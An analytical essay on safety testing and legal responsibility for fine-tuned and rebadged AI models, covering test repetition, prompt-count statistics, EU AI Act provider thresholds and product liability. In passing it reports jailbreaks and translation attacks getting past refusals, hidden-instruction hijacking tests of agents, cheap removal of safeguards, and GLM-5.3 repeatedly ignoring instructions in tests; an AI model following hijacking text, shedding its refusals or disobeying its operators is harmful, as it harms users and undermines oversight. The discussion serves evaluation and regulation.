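A base model's bad test results are more useful to the developer of a derivative than its good ones. If the base model could write working cyberattacks, or if simple jailbreaks worked on it, the developer should assume the same of the derivative until a test shows otherwise. A good result doesn't justify assuming that the derivative will also do well. How much the developer must repeat depends on the test.

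| Test | What the base's result is good for | What to run on the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A minimum for what the derivative can do | Tests close to the new training data; all of them after heavy reinforcement learning |
| Refusals | A list of weak spots to try first | The whole test, on the released version, in every language it serves |
| Honesty | A score to compare with | The whole test, plus questions on the new material |
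| Bias | A warning about known slants | Tests written for the groups and disputes of the country where people will use it |
| Agent behavior | A warning about known weaknesses | The whole test, inside the finished product |
| Performance in the local language | A score to compare with | The whole test, plus a check for abilities lost in other languages |

Dangerous capabilities are the only area where a developer can sometimes skip tests. Training a model on a few thousand customer-service conversations is unlikely to teach it to attack computers. The exception is a large amount of new training, as with GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes an announcement in which Z.ai credits all of the model's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The two models therefore share a base model and differ only in their later training.

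GLM-5.3 has much stronger cyber skills than GLM-5.2. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave models 100 tasks that required taking full control of a real program, and that GLM-5.3 succeeded in four while GLM-5.2 succeeded in none. Four is a small number, and Anthropic sells a competing product, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If a company had trained GLM-5.2's parent in the same way as GLM-5.3 and cited GLM-5.2's test results, it would have badly understated the danger.

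Few developers of derivative models can afford post-training on Z.ai's scale, but Cursor evidently can. It used reinforcement learning on code, which trains skills close to those that matter for cyberattacks. A coding model trained this way needs a new cyber evaluation even if its base model had one.

A capability test should also keep refusals from hiding what the model can do. CAISI turned off the external filters on American models for this purpose but left every model's trained refusals in place. Leaving them in place probably made little difference for GLM-5.2, because it never refused during ten long tasks that involved building an exploit.

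The same model refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, so a developer who had run only those short chat requests would have believed that GLM-5.2 declines to help attackers. A refusal test therefore has to resemble the way people will use the product. It also has to run on the exact version that customers get, with its system prompt and at its final precision, since storing Perplexity's retrained R1 at 8 bits was enough to bring refusals back.

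If the base model's refusals are weak, the derivative starts with weak refusals too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. If the developer publishes the derivative's weights, even strong refusals won't stop a determined user. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The capability result therefore matters more than the refusal result for a published model, while both matter for a chat service.

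Some researchers hope to make refusals last by teaching safety during pretraining instead of adding it at the end. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) examines whether other models can acquire this safety through distillation and keep it after fine-tuning, but limits its conclusions to the tests reported.

Honesty tests check whether a model invents facts, admits what it doesn't know and reports its own actions truthfully. A derivative with a national purpose is at particular risk because its developer usually wants to teach it new facts about the country. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly from fine-tuning and, as they learn them, become more likely to make up answers to other questions. A model that learns more about Japanese law may therefore also become more confident about statutes that don't exist. The base model's score can't reveal this change,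 but a drop from that score would point to the new training as the cause.

The base model's bias test may have covered the wrong groups of people. BBQ, a widely used English benchmark, covers prejudices common in the United States. Researchers have written Korean and Japanese versions because some of its questions make no sense elsewhere and some local prejudices are missing from it. A clean result on BBQ is little evidence of how an Indian model treats different castes. Known political slants are worth retesting because they survive retraining unevenly. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

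Agents need the fullest retest, because their behavior depends on the tools and permissions around the model as well as on the weights. CAISI's hijacking test puts a model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hides an attacker's instructions in them. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks that a program kept improving for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models.

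That result doesn't cover a fine-tuned GLM-5.2 connected to a bank's payment system. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions more eagerly might well make it follow an attacker's instructions too, and CAISI didn't test the bank's tools. A good result on hijacking tests also doesn't imply good behavior in general, because an agent can disobey its owner without an attacker being involved. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular.

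Developers are keenest to test a derivative's performance in its own language, since that is usually the selling point. A buyer should repeat such tests, including HUMAIN's for Arabic, with questions the developer hasn't seen. Safety tests need to cover the same languages. In 2023 Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer 79 percent of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, while fewer than 1 percent worked in English. Today's models are better, but checking refusals only in English still leaves an obvious gap in a derivative's testing. The Canadian study tested only English, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning in Arabic or Korean changes refusals in those languages.

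### How many prompts are enough

A developer who does repeat a test often reports something like "no failures in 200 prompts". This is weaker than it sounds. If a model fails on a fraction p of all requests of the relevant kind, the chance of seeing no failures in n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

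For n = 200, this gives 0.0149, so the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent. A service that receives 10,000 such requests a month could still fail on 150 of them.

A stricter limit needs many more prompts. The numbers below assume that the model passes every one of them.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Prompts needed at 95 percent confidence |
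|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 199 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.5 percent | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

If no prompt produces a failure, the number of prompts needed is roughly three divided by the limit. For a limit of 1 percent, one failure raises the requirement from 299 prompts to 473. A small test can easily expose a bad model, but it can't support a strong claim that a model is safe. A model that refused every request in a set of 30, the size of CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests, could still comply with up to 9.5 percent of similar requests.

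The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. Two hundred rewordings of the same ten questions provide evidence closer to that of ten prompts than 200. The calculation also assumes that users ask only once. Someone trying to break the model will keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 1.5 percent chance of success, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. A developer worried about attackers should therefore also pay people to attack the derivative model, starting with whatever worked on the base model.

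Showing that a derivative is no worse than its base takes even more prompts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5 to 7 percent, a tester needs about 2,200 prompts for each model. In AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to state the statistical model behind such comparisons, which few developers do. Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because the tester can then look only at the prompts on which their answers differ. The tester can do this only if the supplier has named the base.

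## Working out who has the developer's duties under AI law

A company may know which safety tests its derivative model needs and still have no legal duty to run them. AI laws place most duties on whoever counts as the model's developer, and they differ on how much someone must change a model to become its developer. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

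The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as DeepSeek V3, can do a wide range of tasks. An AI system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A company that fine-tunes a base model and sells the result as a chatbot is the provider of the chatbot, but it may not be the provider of the model inside it.

### What the provider of a model must do

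The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text in force since July 2026, lists four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

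The documentation must include the model's evaluation results, but Article 53 doesn't set a safety standard for the model. Providers have to test for danger only if their model has "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The provider must evaluate such a model, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

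Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "open-source" strictly. The licence may require credit, but it may not limit the model to non-commercial use or require a further licence above a certain number of users. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, meet this standard, but the licences for Llama 4, Qwen2.5-72B, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 almost certainly don't. A model also loses the exemption if its developer charges for access, for example by offering it only through a paid website.

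A company that builds on MiniMax M3 can demand documentation from MiniMax, but one that builds on DeepSeek V3 has no such right, because DeepSeek's more generous licence qualifies it for the exemption. The exemption assumes that an open release is already transparent, and it requires the developer to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It does not require the developer to name the base model, so a provider could hide the name and remain exempt from the documentation duties.

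The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

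### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify how much a company must change someone else's model to become its provider. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

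The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the one-third figure more flatly, as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. The difference could matter in a dispute, because if a third is only an indication, the Commission could still pursue a company that drastically changed a model's capabilities with less compute. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

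Training compute is usually estimated as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes it on 100 billion tokens, which is a lot of text for one language or industry:

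Base: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations

The fine-tuning used 0.7 percent of the original compute, well below the one-third threshold. The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule compares only token counts. The company would have to fine-tune on more than 4.9 trillion tokens to become a provider.

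This calculation counts only the weights that are active for each token, because the guidelines' general method counts the operations in each pass through the model. The guidelines also give a formula in which P is the total number of weights, but it is for dense models, which use all their weights every time. Applying it to all 671 billion of DeepSeek V3's weights would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, most of which the model never performs. That figure is well above the threshold for systemic risk, so the choice of method decides whether DeepSeek V3 appears to be a systemic-risk model. It doesn't change the result of the one-third test.

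Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the base has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10²³, the amount above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. The table shows what this means for a base with 37 billion active weights.

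| What the modifier knows about the base | Threshold in operations | Tokens of fine-tuning needed to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Its compute was 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 150 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion |

A modifier who doesn't know the compute of an ordinary base therefore faces a threshold about 33 times lower. This has the useful side effect of giving modifiers a reason to prefer bases whose developers publish their training figures. But modifiers who want a higher threshold also have a reason to estimate the base's compute generously, and the guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent.

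### The rule applied to three known models

If Rakuten offered Rakuten AI 3.0 in the EU, it would almost certainly not count as the provider of the underlying model. To count as the provider, it would have had to train that model further on trillions of tokens. The provider's duties would stay with DeepSeek, which is exempt from the documentation duties because of its MIT licence and has until August 2027 to meet the rest. A European company building on Rakuten's model would therefore have no right under Article 53 to documentation from anyone.

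Cursor, by contrast, says it spent about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into the base, which is about nine times the threshold. Some of that may not count. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines include only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, and much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than about a ninth of its compute counted.

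Composer 2 may even have systemic risk in the legal sense. Under the guidelines, the total compute includes training the base model, the later training, and generating private training data. Moonshot has said that Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If that is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the threshold. Cursor would then have to notify the Commission and test the model for serious dangers, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced. Keeping the weights private makes no difference, because a company that puts its own model into a product sold in the EU has also placed the model on the market.

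HUMAIN may be a provider without any calculation. It commissioned humain-m3 from MiniMax, and in the guidelines' example, a company that has another company develop a model and releases it under its own name is the provider. Another passage supports the opposite conclusion, because it treats all later training by the original provider as part of the same model's life. Under that passage, humain-m3 could still be MiniMax's M3 if MiniMax did the Arabic training. The first reading fits the Act better, because the Act's definition of a provider depends on whose name is on the model.

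If HUMAIN had done the training itself, a trillion Arabic tokens would have taken about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. That is above the fallback threshold for an ordinary base model. But it is less than a third of the compute originally used to train M3, unless MiniMax trained it on fewer than 3 trillion tokens, which would be very few for a model of its size.

### What happens below and above the threshold

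A modifier who passes the threshold counts as a provider but has to document only the modification. The copyright policy and training summary also cover only the new data. However, the AI Office's template for the summary has a field for the models on which the new one depends, so a modifier has to name the base model publicly if they count as a provider, but not otherwise. If the base model has systemic risk, a modifier above the threshold also takes on all the duties for systemic risk.

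Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a smaller modification complies, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick. This seems to leave the original provider responsible, even for changes it didn't make. That can't work for an openly published base model. DeepSeek, for example, doesn't know who has fine-tuned V3 or on what data, so it can't describe the biases that the new data introduced. Orrick warns that if nobody updates the documentation, the Act's aim of transparency fails for the models that have changed.

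A company that modifies a model and uses it only internally also generally doesn't become a provider, according to Schnurr (2026) in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. This applies as long as the model has no systemic risk, doesn't affect people's rights and isn't essential to a service for others. Schnurr finds the last condition hard to apply, because a model used internally may gradually become the basis of something that customers use.

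### If the base's developer never offered it in the EU

According to the guidelines, a foreign developer puts a model on the EU market by uploading it to a public site from which Europeans can download it, even if the developer has no office or customers in the EU. Most base models in the known disputes therefore count as being on the EU market, whatever their developers intended.

Suppose instead that a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and another company builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the product is. The developer is then the model's provider, unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider of the model.

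Some developers exclude the EU from their licences, as Tencent does in several of its licences for Hunyuan models. A company that sells a product based on such a model in the EU has probably breached the licence, and it also takes on duties it can hardly perform. It might have to summarize training data it has never seen, because the exemption from documenting the original training is part of the rule for companies that modify models.

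The guidelines don't cover a case where the base model's developer excluded the EU, a rebadger hid the base model, and a European company bought the result in good faith. Under a literal reading, the duties could fall on the European company, which sells the finished product. Giving them to the rebadger would be more sensible, because it knew about the exclusion and put its own name on the model.

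### Putting a name on a high-risk system

Article 25 seems to address rebadging directly, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market counts as its provider, regardless of compute or whether they make any technical change. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program and offers it under its own name becomes the provider, although its contract with the supplier may divide the obligations differently.

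A company that renames a general-purpose model such as DeepSeek V3 and publishes it doesn't become a provider under Article 25, because the article covers systems and a model is not a system. If the company built the model into a program that ranks job applicants and sold that, it would be the provider of a high-risk system under the ordinary definition. An employer who then resold the program under another name would become its provider under Article 25.

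A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. As an example of a change of purpose, Schnurr describes a company that connects to a general chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system even though it hasn't changed any of the weights. It is less clear whether an employer becomes the provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources starts using it to compare candidates.

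A modification is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the system's original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data and distillation among the changes that can alter a system's risks. Replacing the model inside a product with a newer version may also count as substantial. The rule could therefore apply to a supplier who quietly switches from one foreign base model to another under the same product name, unless the supplier had planned for the switch in the assessment.

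When a new provider takes over, the first one must help. Since the amendments of July 2026, Article 25 specifies that this can include handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The new provider of a derivative lacks this information. But the first provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably say this in their terms.

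The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, setting out the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but not if the tool is a general-purpose model. This requirement seems hard to apply to a model that thousands of companies download without ever contacting its developer. If the model is rebadged, the agreement will be with the rebadger, who may never have had the original test results. Schnurr adds that it is unclear whether a supplier who has ruled out high-risk uses still has to sign an agreement.

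None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The obligations for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The obligations for systems built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Until the duties apply, a buyer has to get the same information by contract. The postponement doesn't affect the duties of model providers.

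### California, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves out nearly all derivatives. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek V3. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

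Responsibility for a derivative of a frontier model is harder to assign. SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so the derivative is itself a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. A company that adds a little fine-tuning to another company's weights hasn't used that much in any ordinary sense, so it probably has no duties. The base model's developer has to report on a substantially modified version only if it releases that version itself. *Trust but Verify* lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still faces. That choice will also matter in New York and Illinois, which have adopted similar frameworks.

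South Korea's AI Basic Act also took effect in January 2026. It distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use someone else's AI in their products, and gives both duties. A company that offers generative AI has to tell users so and label the output, whether or not it trained the model. Companies whose AI is used in "high-impact" areas such as medical care, hiring and lending must manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records. The Act has no equivalent of the one-third rule. But if a developer has already met the high-impact duties for a system, the Act's enforcement decree lets a company that takes over the system rely on that work, as long as the company doesn't significantly change what the system does.

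That is a better test for derivatives than compute because it depends on the system's functions, but it is also vaguer. A company fine-tuning Qwen for hospitals will have trouble knowing in advance whether its change is significant. Korea's separate safety duties start at 10²⁶ operations, as California's do, but the threshold applies to the cumulative compute behind the system. As written, this includes the base model's compute, so a light fine-tune of a very large foreign model could trigger these duties. The highest fine is only 30 million won, about $23,000, and the government promised not to impose fines in the first year.

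China bases these duties on the service offered to the public, not on who trained the model. Under rules from 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. A company that only connects to a model someone else has filed can usually complete a simpler registration. If it trains the model further, it generally has to file for itself, however little compute it used.

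Under the Chinese rules, too, the authorities need to know which base model a company uses. The February 2024 standard that set the 95 percent refusal rate told companies building on another developer's model to use one that had already been filed, which ruled out unregistered foreign bases such as Llama. China replaced that document with a national standard in 2025, so a company planning to use a foreign base should check the newer text. The internet regulator has also told companies to display the name and filing number of the model their service uses. A Chinese user can therefore sometimes find out more about the model behind an app than a European user can. But the system exists largely to control political content, and users can't learn from a filing number how the model did in safety tests. The rules don't cover services that are available only abroad.

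### Whether compute is the right test

The best argument for a compute threshold is that companies can apply it themselves. Korea-linked accounts alone uploaded 1,845 derivative models to Hugging Face in eight months, and most of the people behind them have no lawyer. They can count tokens more easily than they can prove that a model's capabilities have changed only a little. The European Commission says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

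A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike. Training a model with ten times as many weights on the same text takes ten times the compute, so a fixed limit would penalize people for choosing a larger base model. The relative threshold also suits some of the duties it triggers. A company that has used a third of the original compute has probably used a lot of new data, which is a good reason to require a copyright policy and a training summary.

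The threshold is a much worse test for changes in safety. The insecure-code experiment that made GPT-4o give malicious advice used 6,000 examples. If each had 500 tokens, the total would be 3 million, and training DeepSeek V3 on them would take about one five-millionth of its original compute. Editing a model's weights to suppress refusals takes hardly any training compute, as does a merge such as Rio 3.5. The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't foresee how modifications that large change systemic risk, but that provider can't foresee the effect of a small malicious one either.

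Several companies can also change a model in turn without any of them becoming a provider. If three companies each add training worth 30 percent of the original compute, the final model has used nearly twice the compute of the base model, but each company has stayed below the one-third threshold. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates to a high-risk system adds up to a substantial modification. The guidelines contain no such check for models that pass from one company to another.

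The amount of compute used to modify a rebadged model is also hard to verify. Outsiders can compare weights and test behavior, but they can't measure compute. They have to rely on the modifier's own figure, and a company that has hidden the base model may not be candid about the training. The AI Office can demand records, but it first has to suspect that the model is a derivative. A downstream provider can file a complaint about a model's provider, but this is little help if it doesn't know who the provider is.

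The EU could address these objections without treating every hobbyist as a model provider. The Commission can already look beyond compute, because its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could keep the one-third rule for the full set of duties and add indicators for dangerous changes that need little compute, such as removing refusals or training a model for cyberattacks. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold today and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

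## Who pays for harm and who answers for false claims of origin

The AI Act lets authorities fine a model's provider, but it doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation. That person has to rely mainly on product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, or on negligence law, which makes a company pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

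Suppose an EU country's health ministry launches a free health chatbot in January 2027. The domestic company that sells it to the ministry advertises it as a national model it built itself. In fact, the company fine-tuned a foreign developer's open-weight model and deleted the developer's name from the files. A patient taking the blood thinner warfarin asks the chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The chatbot says it is, and the patient suffers serious internal bleeding.

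### The EU's new product liability rules

The patient's best route to compensation is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a date the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved one day earlier to correct an error. Software now counts as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud. The directive applies even though the chatbot is free, because it also covers products made for publicly funded services.

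The patient can claim treatment costs and lost income, and an insurer that has already paid can take over the claim. The directive also covers psychological harm that doctors recognize, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims for such losses, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. EU lawmakers are now split over whether to revive the idea, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

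A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. People can expect more safety from a product presented as a national health service than from a general chatbot. Small print calling its answers "not medical advice" won't make an unsafe product safe.

The seller might object that a wrong answer is only information, which the directive excludes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is different, because its software produces the advice and has no other purpose. Courts will probably treat the dangerous answer as a defect in the software, but none can have ruled on this yet because the rules don't yet apply.

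### Who counts as the manufacturer

Several parties can be liable for the same injury. The patient can demand the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the others.

| Role in the directive | Who has it in this case | When they are liable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the product | The seller | The chatbot is defective, even if the fault lies in a component |
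| Anyone who presents themselves as the maker by putting their name on the product | The seller, and perhaps the ministry | Same |
| Substantial modifier | The seller, if its fine-tuning changed the base enough | The modified model is defective, unless the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect |
| Maker of a component | The base's developer | The base was defective and made the chatbot defective |
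| Importer or EU representative | Nobody for the chatbot, since the seller is domestic | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Distributor | A reseller, if there is one | No liable party in the EU can be identified, and the reseller doesn't name one or its own supplier within a month |

The ministry may count as the manufacturer if users see only its name and crest on the chatbot. It may also count as the manufacturer because it had the chatbot designed. A public body that buys a rebadged model and adds its own name can therefore become liable for a base model it did not know it was using.

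Under the directive, if product safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A lawyer could argue that the European Commission's one-third compute figure is such a threshold, but the Commission uses it to determine who is a model's provider, not to define a substantial modification. The general test doesn't depend on compute, so a few thousand training examples that turn a general model into a confident medical adviser could be enough.

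Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer created or supplied it outside commercial activity. According to the preamble, posting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it to the market unless it is part of a commercial activity. If the base qualifies, the patient can't sue its developer under the directive, but the seller remains liable for any defect in the base.

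It is unclear whether the open-source exemption protects a company such as DeepSeek, which gives away weights under the MIT licence and also sells access to its models. Its lawyers could point out that it receives no money or personal data for downloads. The patient's lawyers could answer that free weights attract paying customers, and that supplying a product can be a commercial activity even when the product is free. An academic group that publishes a model has a much better case for the exemption than DeepSeek does. MiniMax's case for M3 is much worse, because its licence restricts commercial use and so doesn't give everyone the freedoms that open-source software should offer under the directive.

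### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries will miss the 9 December deadline. The table shows the position in August, from Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and adds Germany's adoption of its law in October, which Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
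| Draft law in August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps in August | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress in August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the countries in the lower rows may have adopted laws since. Sweden was close to adopting one in November, but the proposed starting date was 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

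If the patient's country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the patient can't rely directly on the directive against a private seller, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The patient may have a stronger case against the ministry, because EU law sometimes lets people rely on an overdue directive against the state. They may also be able to sue the state for losses its delay caused.

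### American law

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have had to decide whether dangerous advice counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be treated differently.

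A federal court in Florida dealt more directly with chatbots in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using Character.AI's chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed, based on the mother's allegation that Google had contributed to the app's underlying model.

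This ruling was only about whether the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was liable. But it suggests that in an American claim, the patient should argue that the seller released a health chatbot without checking how it handles drug interactions. That is a complaint about the product's design, whereas saying the chatbot told the patient something false sounds more like a complaint about ideas.

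Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, regardless of whether what it sold counts as a product. American judges often use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that the chatbot's answers injure five people a year, at an average loss of $300,000. Before launch, the seller could have asked it 3,000 questions about drug interactions and paid pharmacists $10 to check each answer. If that would have prevented one injury in five, the seller was careless under this formula, because it skipped a $30,000 test that could be expected to prevent $300,000 in losses a year.

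The base model's developer could have run the same test. But it published a general model without knowing that someone would turn it into a health service, so this test would have been one of thousands it might have run. The formula therefore usually puts more of the burden on the seller, unless the flaw would be dangerous in almost any use.

### What the base's developer can say in its defence

A defendant can't avoid liability in either system just because it had no contract with the patient. The EU directive doesn't require one, and American courts began to abandon the requirement in negligence cases with *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* in 1916.

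A licence disclaimer doesn't block the patient's claim either. The directive forbids companies to limit their liability to injured people by contract, and American courts generally don't let such clauses defeat personal injury claims. But if the seller pays the patient and then tries to recover the money from the base model's developer, national law governs that claim, and a court may well hold the seller to a licence that offered the model "as is".

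The developer's best defence is that the seller changed the model. It can argue that its weights were safe enough for a general model when it released them, or that the fault lies in the chatbot's design. Anyone with both models can test this by asking each the patient's question a thousand times under the same settings. If the base gives the dangerous answer a fraction b of the time and the derivative a fraction d, and fine-tuning has only added errors, the share of the derivative's errors that came from the fine-tuning is

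(d − b) / d

If the base model is wrong 3 percent of the time and the derivative 12 percent, the seller's share of the blame is 9/12, or 75 percent, and the developer can fairly blame the seller. If the base is wrong 10 percent of the time, the seller's share drops to 2/12, or about 17 percent. Fine-tuning may also have corrected some of the base's errors while adding others, in which case the formula understates the seller's share. A base that is wrong 10 percent of the time can still be free of legal defect, because people may not be entitled to expect reliable medical advice from a general model.

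A fine-tuned model also fits awkwardly into rules about components. A wheel is still recognizable after the factory attaches it to a car, but fine-tuning can change every weight in the base model. The base model's developer could therefore say that its product no longer exists inside the chatbot. This seems too convenient when a test shows that the base model gave the same dangerous answer before fine-tuning.

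The release date may help the developer too. If its base model reached the EU market before 9 December 2026, as DeepSeek V3 did, the developer can argue that only the 1985 product liability rules apply, and lawyers never fully agreed on whether those rules covered software.

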